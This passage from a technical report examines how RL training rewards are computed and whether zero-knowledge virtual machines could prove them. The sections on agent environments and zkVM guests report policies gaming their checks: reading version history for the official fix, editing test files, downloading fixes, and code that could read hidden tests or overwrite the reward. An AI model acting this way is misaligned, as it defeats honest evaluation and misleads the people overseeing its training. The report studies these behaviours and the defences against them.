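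A grader's settings also affect the reward. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and tested four graders on the resulting pairs. Two of the graders were Math-Verify, one set to read LaTeX and the other to read plain expressions, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Among fractions and decimals, the plain-expression setting rejected 19.1% of the equivalent answers. Another grader crashed on 12.7% of its inputs, so the definition of $f$ must also specify the reward for a crash.

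### Unit-test runners

For a programming question, the checker first has to find the program in the policy's answer. Ji and colleagues' checker looked for the markers around a block of Python or C++ code. It then ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the system from harmful programs.

If a question asked for a function, the sandbox turned each test into an assertion, such as `assert fib(10) == 55` for a Fibonacci function. If it asked for a complete program, as programming contests do, the sandbox gave the program its input as text and compared what it printed with the expected output. The reward was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise.

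A runner of this kind writes the code to a file, compiles it if necessary and runs it in a new process with time and memory limits. The reward is usually 0 if the output is wrong, the program crashes or it exceeds either limit. The runner depends on an interpreter or compiler, the language's standard library, any packages the program imports and the operating system.

A correct program can fail by exceeding the time limit. The simplest recursive Fibonacci program makes 177 function calls to compute `fib(10)` but about 30 million to compute `fib(35)`, which takes Python a few seconds. If the limit is three seconds, the reward may depend on how busy the machine is. Ji and colleagues spread their sandbox over several machines and managed its queue of jobs, partly to prevent unexpected timeouts.

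Contest problems typically allow a few seconds and a few hundred megabytes of memory, but the test suites of real software projects need more. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran thousands of checks on code changes written by AI agents, giving each run 8 gibibytes of memory. In the larger of their two main experiments, 11,574 runs took 68.55 hours of container time, or about 21 seconds each. In the other, which used harder tasks, runs averaged about 56 seconds, and the tests for four JavaScript tasks needed more than 8 gibibytes.

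The tests must stay hidden from the policy, which could otherwise write a program that just returns 55 when given 10. Assertions are harder to hide because they run in the same process as the policy's code, which could search that process for the expected values. A runner that compares printed output can keep the expected text outside the process.

### Formal proof checkers

In formal mathematics, the policy writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Lean's large front end reads the text, fills in details that the policy left out and runs tactics, which are small programs that search for pieces of the proof. It produces a proof term, which spells out the whole argument. Lean's kernel, a program of several thousand lines, then checks that the term proves the stated theorem.

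Take the theorem 2 + 2 = 4. Lean defines natural numbers by starting from zero and repeatedly applying a successor function $S$, so 2 is $S(S(0))$. It defines addition by the rules $n + 0 = n$ and $n + S(m) = S(n + m)$. Applying the second rule twice and the first rule once gives

$$2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.$$

The kernel computes both sides, finds that they are the same and accepts the proof. If the theorem had said 5, the two sides would have differed, and the kernel would have rejected it. (The real kernel has a shortcut for arithmetic on large numbers.)

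A reward program must check a little more than whether Lean accepts a proof, because Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof and only gives a warning. The program must reject any proof that relies on `sorry` or on axioms outside a permitted list. It must also confirm that the policy proved the theorem it was given instead of an easier one.

Short proofs often take seconds to check, though loading Lean's main mathematical library can require several gigabytes of memory. The checker needs no secret data, because the theorem is in the prompt and the checker never uses a reference proof. If someone has written a reference proof, the trainer must keep it from the policy.

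Lean also has a better time limit, which by default counts memory allocations instead of seconds. A proof that exceeds the limit on a slow machine therefore also exceeds it on a fast one with the same version of Lean. The front end changes between versions, so a tactic that finds a proof in one version may fail in the next. If the trainer commits to the finished proof term as the rollout, $f$ only needs the kernel and the extra checks, not the front end.

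Tools for proving programs correct usually do more computation than the Lean kernel, because an automatic solver searches for much of the proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses three such tools, Dafny, Nagini and Verus. It describes its environment as deterministic apart from timeouts, which count as failures, and treats the tool's version as part of the experiment's specification. A solver that finishes just within the time limit on one machine may exceed it on another, so these rewards are somewhat less repeatable than those from the Lean kernel.

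### Agent environments

In an agent task, the policy reads files, edits them and runs commands on a computer for dozens of turns. The reward depends on the computer's final state. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such training, built mainly at Huawei. Each rollout gets a fresh container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the project's code and packages installed. A program called a harness passes the policy's commands to the container and returns the results. When the policy finishes, the system runs tests it had withheld until then and returns a reward of 0 or 1.

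The team timed 3,699 of these rollouts, in seconds:

| Stage | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the container | 7.7 | 21.6 | 275.2 |
| Setting up the harness | 4.0 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| The policy's work | 708.4 | 840.5 | 2,801.1 |
| Running the hidden tests | 4.1 | 35.9 | 928.5 |

Computing the reward usually takes a few seconds, but one check in a hundred takes more than 15 minutes. The software is also far larger than a math grader. The 235 container images that Ding and colleagues downloaded for their experiments averaged about 1.5 GB each when compressed.

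The policy can explore the machine here, so it has many more ways to find hidden data. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues saw policies read the project's version history, which can contain the official fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. Policies edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%, and 1.9% downloaded the official fix. LEGO-RL now hides the history until grading, undoes changes to test files, and restricts the network with a firewall that the policy cannot alter.

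Du and colleagues also put the packages that the tests need into the container image, so grading does not depend on a download. This increased the median check time from 2.72 to 3.81 seconds, but they kept the change because it makes rewards more reproducible.

LEGO-RL excludes rollouts that end in an infrastructure failure, such as a container that does not start. These made up 2.4% to 7.1% of rollouts, depending on the harness. Excluding them is sensible because they don't measure the policy's ability, but a dishonest trainer could mislabel other rollouts as infrastructure failures to exclude them too. For example, if the rewards in a group are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the trainer labels one of the wrong answers as a broken container, the weight of the right answer falls from 1.73 to 1.41 and the weights of the remaining wrong answers move from −0.58 to −0.71. The definition of $f$ therefore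 needs a third result, "discard", with an exact rule for when it applies.

*Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each task two tests. The first runs before the policy starts and confirms that the environment is in the right starting state. If the task is to repair a broken configuration file, this test could confirm that the file is there and is broken. After the policy has finished, the system copies the second test into the sandbox, runs it and deletes it, so the policy never has access to it.

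Before training, the team put all 14,601 of its task environments through this process up to the starting check and found that 6.9% (about 1,000) were invalid, including 5.9% that failed their own starting check. The reward for a rollout in one of these would probably have had little to do with what the policy did. The team retried intermittent errors and counted only consistent failures as invalid, so the figure measures broken tasks rather than disagreement between runs. A broken task can still be deterministic, so it would be possible to produce a valid proof of its reward, but that proof would be useless.

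*Train What You Deploy* also describes a grading method that makes agent tasks easier to state as a function. For tasks that change a project's code, the system extracts the policy's edits as a patch, applies the patch to a clean copy of the original container and runs the tests there. The reward then depends only on the patch, the container image and the tests. Tasks that involve running services or system settings don't reduce to a patch, so for those $f$ has to start from a snapshot of the whole machine or repeat every command the policy gave.

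### Why a second run can give a different reward

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists the common causes as outside services, assertions that depend on the time, race conditions and random data.

A race condition occurs when a result depends on the order in which a program's threads, or parallel strands, run. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that starts at 0. If the first finishes before the second begins, the counter ends at 2. If both read the 0 before either writes its result, both write 1, and the counter ends at 1. The operating system sets the order, which can change when the machine is busy.

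Order can vary even without threads. Each time Python starts, it normally picks a new random seed for hashing strings, which can change the order in which a program goes through a set of words. A test that compares the printed set with a fixed line of text will then pass on some runs and fail on others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* that hashing, set order and time zones accounted for most of the unstable tasks they removed from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks. Fixing the hash seed and the clock removes these causes, but the order in which the file system listed files still varied somewhat.

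Packages are a more common problem when time passes between the original check and the rerun. If a task's instructions ask for the latest version of a package, two runs a month apart may install different software. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) ran the official solutions to 129 tasks. All should have passed, but only 37 did. Adding missing test packages raised this to 68, and installing a version of one package that suited each project's age raised it to 105. In 44 tasks, the solution failed because one package, starlette, was too new.

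Tests that use the network depend on servers that can change or disappear. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of every package and recorded the replies of outside servers, so that later runs received the same replies.

Cutting off the network entirely is simpler but can change which solutions count as correct. Ding and colleagues rebuilt a package store with only the packages that the official solution needed. On tasks chosen because this restriction might matter, 6 of 15 solutions that had passed the original tests failed with the rebuilt store because they used other package versions. All six passed once the team supplied the missing versions, so a fixed environment makes a reward repeatable but not necessarily correct.

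Some checkers generate random test inputs, which makes it harder for a policy to memorise the answers. Recording the seed makes those inputs repeatable. As with a generative judge, the trainer must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the rollout, or it could search for a seed whose inputs a faulty program handles correctly.

### How often repeated checks disagree

The best measurement comes from Ding and colleagues, who repeated 1,929 archived evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself. They ran each evaluation three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. With four processors, two evaluations (0.1%), both of the same task, gave different results across the three runs. They were also the only evaluations whose majority result changed with less processing power. No run reached its time limit, which probably explains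 why reducing processing power made so little difference.

Changing the environment had a larger effect. In 23 evaluations (1.19%), all six reruns disagreed with the archived result. Seven of these disagreements followed a revision of the list of required tests, and nine came from tests that needed a web page the rerun could not reach. The other seven had no known cause and disappeared on a second machine. When the team used newly built container images, 16 majority results (0.83%) changed.

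An auditor who reran the 512 rewards in each DeepSeek-R1 training step would therefore expect about one disagreement every two steps at the lower rate and about six per step at the higher rate. Both rates may underestimate disagreement on training tasks in general, because all 1,929 evaluations came from three well-known projects in a benchmark that people had already screened for quality.

Less carefully selected tasks give less consistent results. Li, Wang and colleagues ran each task's official solution three times, with different random seeds and the tests in a different order. They discarded 6.8% of the tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% of those from another collection, SWE-rebench, because the results differed. These are percentages of tasks, not of single checks, and shuffling the tests is more likely to change the results than repeating them in the same order.

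Three runs also miss many unstable tests. A test that fails at random 5% of the time gives the same result three times in a row with probability $0.95^3 + 0.05^3$, or about 86%. More runs on the same machine may not help. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky, using different hardware. Only 62 (45.3%) changed their result there, and 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs. So a test that looks stable on the trainer's machine could be unstable on the auditor's.

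Software teams often rerun flaky tests, which is risky when the result is a reward. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams reran 3.2% of builds and that the outcome changed for 67.73% of those. People tend to rerun builds they suspect, so this rate does not apply to builds in general, but it shows how much selective reruns can change results. Under the same work's rules, a retry is acceptable only if the record shows that the code and test were identical and the environment differed. It calls repeated attempts with a deterministic test "score-shopping". For rewards, the trainer should commit to a retry rule before training and record every attempt.

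Repeating only the check is much more reliable than repeating the whole task, because the agent may write different code each time. *One Run Is Not Enough* ran a small coding agent twice on the same 48 tasks under the same conditions, and the outcome changed on nine of them (18.75%). The trainer therefore has to store the final patch or machine state and compute the reward from that.

The four kinds of checker differ most in how much software $f$ has to include:

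| Checker | Determinism | Size of software | Ease of stating as a fixed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math grader | High, except for comparisons near the time limit | Python, a parser and an algebra library | Easy once versions, settings and the result of a crash are fixed |
| Unit-test runner | High for simple programs, lower with threads or tight limits | A compiler or interpreter, libraries and an operating system | Moderate, because time and memory limits need exact definitions |
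| Formal proof checker | Very high for Lean's kernel, lower for tools that search for proofs | Several thousand lines for the kernel, much more with the front end | Easiest if the rollout is a finished proof term |
| Agent environment | Lowest, and dependent on the task | A full container image, often over 1 GB | Hard, but easier if the reward depends only on a patch |

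## Can a zero-knowledge virtual machine run those programs?

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, can run a checker if it compiles to the machine's instruction set and needs nothing from the outside world. Simple math graders and the kernels of formal proof checkers meet both conditions, but most agent environments meet neither. A zkVM can run Python programs through an interpreter, but this takes many more instructions.

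To prove a reward model's score, developers build equations for that network. The developers of a zkVM instead write equations for a simple processor, which every program for that processor can use. zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic software, describes the equations as implementing a loop that reads and carries out one instruction at a time. Most zkVMs use RISC-V, an open instruction set that ordinary compilers support. A compiler turns a Rust or C program into a list of instructions, each encoded as a number, usually of 32 bits. *Pushing the limits of RISC-V emulation* (Shukla, 2026) breaks down the instruction `add x5, x6, x7`, which adds the contents of registers 6 and 7 and puts the sum in register 5. Three groups of its bits select the operation, and the other three identify the registers.

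### A three-instruction program

Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, use a short program to illustrate a simplified zkVM. The program writes 3 to memory address −4 and 1 to address −8, then adds the two numbers and writes the sum to address −12. The zkVM runs the program and records each step as a row in a table called the execution trace. If both counters start at 0, the trace is:

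| Clock | Program counter | Instruction | First value | Second value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Store at −4 | 3 | | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | Store at −8 | 1 | | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | Add −4 and −8, write to −12 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The program counter holds the position of the current instruction. Two equations link each row to the next one:

$$\text{clock}_{i+1} = \text{clock}_i + 1, \qquad \text{counter}_{i+1} = \text{counter}_i + 4.$$

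Instructions that jump to another part of the program have their own rule for the counter. A lookup, like those for a network's activation functions, shows that each row's instruction matches the one at the counter's position in the committed program. Without this lookup, a trainer could replace any instruction with one that writes a reward of 1. A second lookup checks that the triple (3, 1, 4) is in a table of additions, where every row must satisfy $a + b = c$.

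A 32-bit processor's addition wraps around at $2^{32}$, while a finite field wraps around at its prime. As Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, explain, zkVMs typically deal with this by splitting each number into bytes. One way to add the lowest bytes is to require

$$a_0 + b_0 = c_0 + 256\,k_0, \qquad k_0 \in \{0, 1\},$$

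and to pass the carry $k_0$ to the equation for the next byte. For 200 + 100, the lowest byte is 44 and the carry is 1, and 44 + 256 = 300. Dropping the carry from the fourth byte gives the wrap-around at $2^{32}$. Lookups confirm that each part of the result lies between 0 and 255. A production zkVM has hundreds of thousands of equations like these.

None of the equations so far shows that the third instruction read the right numbers. A trainer could enter 50 and 1 as its inputs and 51 as its result, and the addition would be correct. To prevent this, the prover can list every memory access and sort the list by address and then by time:

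| Address | Clock | Access | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 2 | Write | 4 |
| −8 | 1 | Write | 1 |
| −8 | 2 | Read | 1 |
| −4 | 0 | Write | 3 |
| −4 | 2 | Read | 3 |

Each read must have the same address and value as the row above it, so a read of 50 from address −4 would fail. The prover must also show that the sorted list contains the same accesses as the original. It uses a random multiplier to merge each access into one number $w_i$, then shows that the product of all the terms $\beta - w_i$ is the same for both lists at a random point $\beta$.

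The prover then encodes the columns as polynomials, commits to them and proves that all the equations hold. The methods are closely related to those used for neural networks. *Jolt Alpha*, a16z crypto's manual for the zkVM Jolt, describes a design built around sumcheck and lookups.

### Splitting a long run

Useful checks take many thousands or millions of steps, and the prover has to hold data about every step. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* (2026) reports that the newest version of Jolt uses about 200 bytes of memory per cycle, where a cycle is roughly one instruction. A billion-cycle run would therefore need about 200 GB if the prover handled it in one piece.

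Many zkVMs avoid this by cutting the run into segments. Each segment's proof includes digests of the registers and memory at the segment's start and end. A small program checks the proofs of two neighbouring segments and confirms that the first ends in the state where the second begins. The zkVM then proves that it ran this program correctly, and that proof replaces the two. Repeating this reduces eight segment proofs to one in three rounds. According to Axiom's *intro to openvm*, the zkVM OpenVM can prove programs of any length by combining segment proofs. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkvm architecture whitepaper details* lists the splitting rule among the things developers should document for auditors, since a mistake there could join segments that don't belong together.

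Different machines can prove different segments at the same time, but the program must first run sequentially. Shukla, who works on OpenVM, timed a program that took about 100 milliseconds as ordinary machine code and three to four seconds in OpenVM's interpreter. Translating the RISC-V instructions into the host machine's instructions beforehand removes much of that delay.

Despite the name, a zkVM's proofs do not always hide the run. For example, a16z crypto announced zero knowledge as a later addition to the new version of Jolt. A trainer with hidden tests has to check that the version it uses has this property.

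### What a checker expects from its computer

A unit-test runner relies on an operating system for its processes, files and time limits, and a zkVM normally doesn't have one. The program inside the zkVM, called the guest, receives input, computes and returns output. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) adds that the guest has no parallel threads and must emulate floating-point arithmetic with integer instructions, which is extremely compute-intensive.

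Most of the missing parts have a possible replacement:

| What the checker uses | What a guest could use |
|---|---|
| Separate processes | An interpreter or emulator that runs the policy's program inside the guest |
| Threads | A scheduler that switches between them after a fixed number of instructions |
| Files | A file system in memory, loaded from a committed image |
| Network | Replies that the trainer recorded and committed to before training |
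| Containers | An emulated computer with its own operating system |
| Compiled Python packages | The same packages rebuilt for RISC-V, or substitutes in plain Python |
| GPU kernels | Slow emulation, or a separate proof of the matrix arithmetic |

A virtual machine can support a programming language without supplying these parts. For example, OpenVM accepts Rust programs that use the standard library, but a function that opens a file still needs something to provide the file.

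The lack of an operating system helps isolate the policy's code. In a guest without access to the host computer, a program written by the policy cannot download an official fix or search a disk for the tests, which an ordinary runner needs a sandbox and a firewall to prevent. The tests are still in the guest's memory, though, and compiled code from the policy could read them or overwrite the reward. The checker therefore has to run that code in an interpreter or emulator that gives it separate memory.

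Some zkVMs let the guest request data from the host during the run. The trainer controls the host and can choose the replies. If a test needs the date, a dishonest trainer could supply whichever date makes it pass. The reward program should therefore accept data from the host only if it matches a commitment.

### Running Python

EQTY Lab has shown that a zkVM can run Python scripts. The company compiled a version of RustPython, a Python interpreter written in Rust, to RISC-V and runs it inside RISC Zero, one of the most widely used zkVMs. Its tool, *PyZero*, takes a script with its arguments and produces a proof file. Users can hide chosen lines or arguments, or run the script without making a proof.

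The guest program is always the interpreter, so a single digest identifies it no matter how many scripts it runs. This suits the reward relation because the trainer can put the interpreter and the checker in $c_f$, the policy's program in $c_y$ and the tests in $c_h$, and keep the same $c_f$ for the whole training run.

But PyZero is a prototype. Building it requires a pre-release version of RISC Zero's tools from February 2024, and EQTY Lab has published no packaged release. RustPython also differs from the standard interpreter, CPython, and cannot load packages such as NumPy that contain machine code compiled for CPython. So a script that passes in an ordinary sandbox may fail in PyZero.

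EQTY Lab doesn't give cycle counts, but ordinary running times allow a rough estimate. Suppose a desktop processor executes 3 billion instructions per second. CPython takes about 20 milliseconds to start, which is 60 million instructions. If the 30 million or so calls for `fib(35)` take three seconds, each one uses about 300 instructions, whereas compiled code might use 15. If RISC-V needs about as many instructions as the desktop processor, the cycle counts are:

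| Step | In a Python interpreter | Compiled to RISC-V |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | 60 million | A few thousand |
| `fib(10)`, 177 calls | 53,000 | 2,700 |
| `fib(35)`, 30 million calls | 9 billion | 450 million |

RustPython is generally slower than CPython, so its figures are probably higher.

For a short test, starting the interpreter takes almost all the cycles. A trainer can reduce the number of starts by running all of a rollout's tests after a single one. It could also save a copy of the guest's memory just after the interpreter has started, commit to the copy and begin every run from there. Loading the copy adds work, because the prover must show that each block of memory it loads belongs to the committed copy. Gassmann and colleagues found that moving blocks of memory in and out was one of the main sources of overhead in zkVMs.

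A math grader such as Math-Verify requires more computation because it loads SymPy. Loading takes a few tenths of a second on an ordinary computer, or about a billion instructions, before the grader compares anything. A trainer can measure the exact number of instructions before deciding whether to prove such a grader's execution. *vApps* (2025), a paper on the zkVM SP1, describes a mode that executes a program without proving it and reports how much work the proof would need. In experiments by Gassmann and colleagues, counting a program's cycles took about a second on average.

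Microsoft Research announced Magnetar, a system for proving general-purpose programs, in October 2026. *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar* (2026), a post by Srinath Setty, describes it as faster than earlier systems, resistant to quantum computers and compatible with standard programming languages. Language compatibility would make it easier to reuse an existing grader's source code. Python checkers would still need an interpreter and their packages, and agent tasks would still need an operating system.

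### Why precompiles help hashing more than Python

*Unaligned Incentives* (2025), a study of pricing in blockchain systems, explains that proving takes more computation as the number of cycles rises. The exception is work that the zkVM moves to separate tables with their own equations. A precompile is a special-purpose circuit of this kind for one common operation. Gassmann and colleagues give the example of a precompile for the hash function SHA-2, which replaces thousands of ordinary instructions.

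If a compiled grader reads a rollout of 20,000 characters and uses 10 instructions per character to search for the boxed answer, the search takes 200,000 cycles. The grader also has to hash the text to show that the rollout matches $c_y$. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so it splits the rollout into 313 blocks. At 5,000 instructions per block, hashing takes about 1.6 million cycles, about eight times as many as the search. If a precompile reduced each block to the equivalent of 100 cycles, the total would fall from about 1.8 million cycles to about 230,000.

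The same precompile would save only about 0.15% in a Python grader that uses a billion cycles. No single operation accounts for most of Python's work. The interpreter spends its time reading operations, checking types, looking up names and moving objects in memory, and the mix changes from program to program. A precompile for multiplying large integers would help a script that computes large factorials but not one that sorts words.

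Improvements to the basic machine help an interpreter more because they apply to every instruction. RISC-V has only 32 registers, so compiled programs constantly move values between registers and memory. Alt's *Faster zkVM proofs via WebAssembly and crush* avoids much of this movement by compiling programs to WebAssembly, an instruction set designed for web browsers, and then to a format that suits a zkVM. Without precompiles, proofs were 1.45 times faster for an Ethereum program and 1.58 times faster for a hash function. The method also produced a proof for a large program in Go, a language whose programs include their own memory manager.

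### Counting instructions instead of seconds

A guest can count instructions instead of seconds and stop a program at the same point on every machine. At 3 billion instructions per second, a three-second limit becomes 9 billion instructions. The definition of $f$ must fix the interpreter's exact build as well as the limit, because another build may use more instructions for the same program.

The guests considered here have no timer to interrupt a running program and enforce the limit, so an endless loop in the policy's code would never return control to the checker. An interpreter can count the Python operations it performs, but one operation can take almost any amount of work. For example, the final power in `7 ** 10**8` is a single operation whose result has about 85 million digits. The interpreter's arithmetic routines therefore need counters too. For a compiled language, the compiler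 can add a counter to every loop and function. Alternatively, an emulator inside the guest can run the compiled code, count each instruction and stop at any point. Shukla's interpreter was 30 to 40 times slower than ordinary machine code, and an emulator with a similar overhead would multiply the number of cycles by about as much.

An instruction limit also caps the price of a proof, and failed rollouts are the most likely to reach that limit. With a limit of 9 billion instructions, an endless loop takes about 150 times as many cycles as a short Python test that passes. A trainer could lower the limit to 100 million, which would leave 40 million for the policy's program after Python starts. Some slow but correct programs would then get a reward of 0, and the policy would learn to write faster ones.

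That may be a good lesson, but the number of instructions is a poor measure of real speed. Gassmann and colleagues describe a compiler optimisation that replaces a division with several simpler operations. It made code 3.5 times faster on an ordinary processor but made proving 40% slower in RISC Zero, where most instructions take about the same amount of work to prove. A policy rewarded for using few instructions would learn to avoid such optimisations. Rewards for fast code on ordinary processors or GPUs depend on physical measurements, so tasks that use them don't suit a zkVM.

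The other sources of variation are easier to remove. The checker can fix Python's hash seed and list files in alphabetical order. It can derive the time from the instruction count, so a program waiting for one second doesn't wait forever. If it runs threads, it can switch between them every 1,000 instructions. A program with a race condition then gives the same result each time, although the result may still be wrong.

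All the software has to match a commitment, and checking this takes many cycles for large packages. A 1.5 GB container image has 23 million blocks to hash, which takes 2.3 billion cycles at 100 cycles per block. With a Merkle tree, the guest can load only the files it needs and prove that each one belongs to the image.

### Proving that a run failed

A zkVM needs to produce proofs for wrong answers as well as right ones. If it produced no proof when the guest program crashed, a trainer could withhold the proof of a successful run and claim that the program had crashed.

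The harm depends on how the auditor treats missing proofs. In a group of four rollouts, two right and two wrong, GRPO gives the right answers weights of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the auditor counts a missing proof as a reward of 0, the trainer can withhold the proof for one right answer and change that answer's weight to −0.58. If the auditor lets the trainer drop a rollout with no proof from the group, the trainer can cheat just as it could by mislabelling rollouts as infrastructure failures.

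The solution is to make the reward program finish normally whatever the policy's code does. An outer program runs that code inside an interpreter or emulator, catches any crash and returns

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the code finishes within } N \text{ instructions and passes every test,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A crash, an endless loop and a syntax error then all produce an ordinary proof that $r = 0$. The outer program must also limit the code's memory and reserve enough for itself, or a program that fills the memory would crash the checker too. The auditor can therefore require one proof for every rollout. A grader that takes its input from a stored rollout no longer needs a "discard" result for broken containers, because it doesn't start any containers.

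The same program can crash on one machine and keep running on another. On most desktop processors, dividing an integer by zero stops the program. A RISC-V processor must continue with a quotient of −1 and a remainder equal to the number being divided, as Wen and colleagues note. A C++ program that divides by zero could therefore crash in an ordinary sandbox but pass its tests in a RISC-V zkVM. Python and Rust check for zero and report an error on both machines, and a C++ compiler could add the same check. In any case, the trainer should run the proved version of the checker during training, just as it should score with the integer version of a reward model.

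The outer program cannot help if the zkVM itself has a fault. zkSecurity uses the term completeness bug for a fault that makes it impossible to prove a correct run. A trainer should state before training what it will do in such a case, such as making the proof with a second zkVM. Otherwise, it could use a real fault as an excuse for a missing proof.

### Compiling inside or outside the proof

When the policy writes C++ or Rust, a compiler has to turn that code into machine code before the tests can run. If the trainer compiles it outside the proof, the proof covers only the machine code. The trainer could then compile a correct program from somewhere else and prove that it passed, even if the policy wrote a faulty one.

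An auditor who is allowed to see the source code can compile it again and compare the results. This requires a compiler that always produces the same machine code from the same source. If the source is secret, the trainer has to prove that the machine code was compiled from it. a16z crypto's *Building Jolt* suggests that software registries could similarly prove that a published program came from particular source code.

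A proof of compilation has two parts. The first shows that the committed compiler turned the text behind $c_y$ into machine code with a certain digest. The second shows that machine code with that digest passed the tests. Production compilers are large, and a compilation that takes one second on a desktop would need about 3 billion cycles at the rate assumed earlier.

A small compiler that does no optimisation would take far fewer cycles, but its output would run more slowly. Gassmann and colleagues found that the usual optimisation settings reduced proving time by more than 40%. For `fib(10)`, which needs only a few thousand cycles, the small compiler is the better choice. Interpreting the source avoids compilation, which is one reason to train on Python problems even though the interpreter adds cycles.

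### Which checkers fit

**Math graders** can run in a zkVM today if someone rewrites them in a compiled language. Many questions need only exact fractions, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. The grader can recognise 0.5, or 5/10, as equal to 1/2 because 5 × 2 = 10 × 1. For algebraic answers, it could compare the values of both expressions at random points modulo a large prime. At $x = 5$, for example, $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ are both 36. This works for polynomials and their ratios but not for every expression that SymPy can handle, and the trainer must not choose the points. A rewritten grader will disagree with Math-Verify on some answers, so the trainer has to use it for training as well as for the proof. Running the original Math-Verify in a zkVM is possible in principle, but it is a poor choice because loading SymPy takes a billion cycles.

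**Unit-test runners** suit a zero-knowledge virtual machine when the policy's programs are short, use one thread and need only the language's standard library. PyZero provides much of what is needed for Python, but the instruction limit, the outer program that catches failures, and the commitments would still have to be added. Each compiled package needs separate work, so a trainer should probably use only training problems that don't require compiled packages.

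**Formal proof checkers** have the best published evidence. Pi Squared's *Benchmarking of π² ZK Metamath checkers* (2024) covers a checker for Metamath, a very simple formal language, in seven zkVMs. The company ran the tests on a machine with four RTX 4090 graphics cards. The proving times on graphics cards, with software from January 2025, were:

| Symbols in the input | SP1 | RISC Zero |
|---|---|---|
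| 39 | 0.69 s | 0.97 s |
| 6,249 | 0.74 s | 1.36 s |
| 73,862 | 3.47 s | 13.53 s |
| 258,135 | 10.15 s | 52.44 s |

SP1 took almost the same time on all inputs of up to about 6,000 symbols, so most of that time was probably fixed overhead. Checking the proofs took less than a tenth of a second. Results varied greatly between zkVMs. Nexus took 512 seconds on the 39-symbol input, and Jolt, running without a graphics card, ran out of time or memory on the 73,862-symbol input. Some of the zkVM versions tested were early prototypes.

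Lean's kernel is more complicated than a Metamath checker because it has to evaluate definitions as well as compare symbols. It is still a fairly small, deterministic program, and there is at least one independent version in Rust. The size of Lean's mathematical library is manageable, because the trainer could prove once that the kernel accepts the library, commit to its theorems in a Merkle tree, and load only those that a rollout uses.

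Lean's front end is harder to deal with. If the policy writes tactics and the proof of the reward covers only the kernel, a trainer can take a failed rollout, attach a correct proof term that the policy did not write, and obtain a valid reward of 1. The trainer must therefore prove the front end's execution too, or train the policy to write complete proof terms, which fit a zkVM much better but are longer and less natural to write.

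**Agent environments** mostly do not fit in a zkVM. Even when a task reduces to a patch, its tests still have to run on a whole computer. Ding and colleagues gave each test run 8 gibibytes of memory, but the six zkVMs that Wen and colleagues examined use 32-bit addresses, which can refer to only 4. Some language runtimes, including the common ones for JavaScript, also generate machine code while they run, and a zkVM that requires every instruction to be in the committed program cannot execute that code directly.

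Emulating a computer inside the guest could solve these problems, but it would take far more computation. Runs in the larger experiment by Ding and colleagues averaged about 21 seconds, or roughly 60 billion instructions if one processor was busy throughout. With an emulator that multiplies the work by 30 to 40, one reward would take about 2 trillion cycles. A trainer could still prove the rewards for selected tasks, such as patches to small libraries in plain Python whose tests run in a fraction of a second.

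## Could proving keep up with the number of rewards in a training run?

Proving could keep up with math graders and short compiled tests, using far less computing power than the training itself. It could not keep up with agent tasks. Reward models and longer Python tests fall in between: proving them takes from about a quarter to eleven times as much computing power as the training. For a checker, the estimate needs three numbers:

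$$\text{GPU-seconds} = \frac{\text{rewards} \times \text{cycles per reward}}{\text{cycles proved per second}}.$$

A GPU-second is one second of work by one graphics processor.

### How many rewards a run produces

*Ring-lite* (Ling Team, 2025) describes how the developer Inclusion AI trained a model with 16.8 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and science. In each step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, which required 8,192 rewards, 16 times as many as in a DeepSeek-R1 step. The team had about 73,000 problems in mathematics, 14,000 in programming and 3,833 in science, so one pass through them takes about 177 steps and produces 1.45 million rewards.

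DeepSeek's run produced about 5.3 million rewards in 10,400 steps, each smaller than Ring-lite's. The calculations below assume 1,000 steps of Ring-lite's size, or 8.2 million rewards. The leading laboratories may produce far more, but they publish few details of their runs. The computation needed for proving rises in proportion to the number of rewards.

For programming problems, the Ring-lite team built a sandbox that handles 8,000 requests a second and returns each result in under a second. At that speed it could score all 8,192 answers in a training step in about one second. The policy takes much longer to write them, and some are over 20,000 tokens long. If a step takes ten minutes, the run produces only about 14 rewards a second on average. A prover only has to match this average rate, because it can work through one batch while the policy writes the next.

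The sandbox's response time also gives a rough estimate of how much computation a check takes. A processor that executes 3 billion instructions a second executes a billion in a third of a second, so a demanding Python test could plausibly take a billion cycles. A short compiled test might take ten million.

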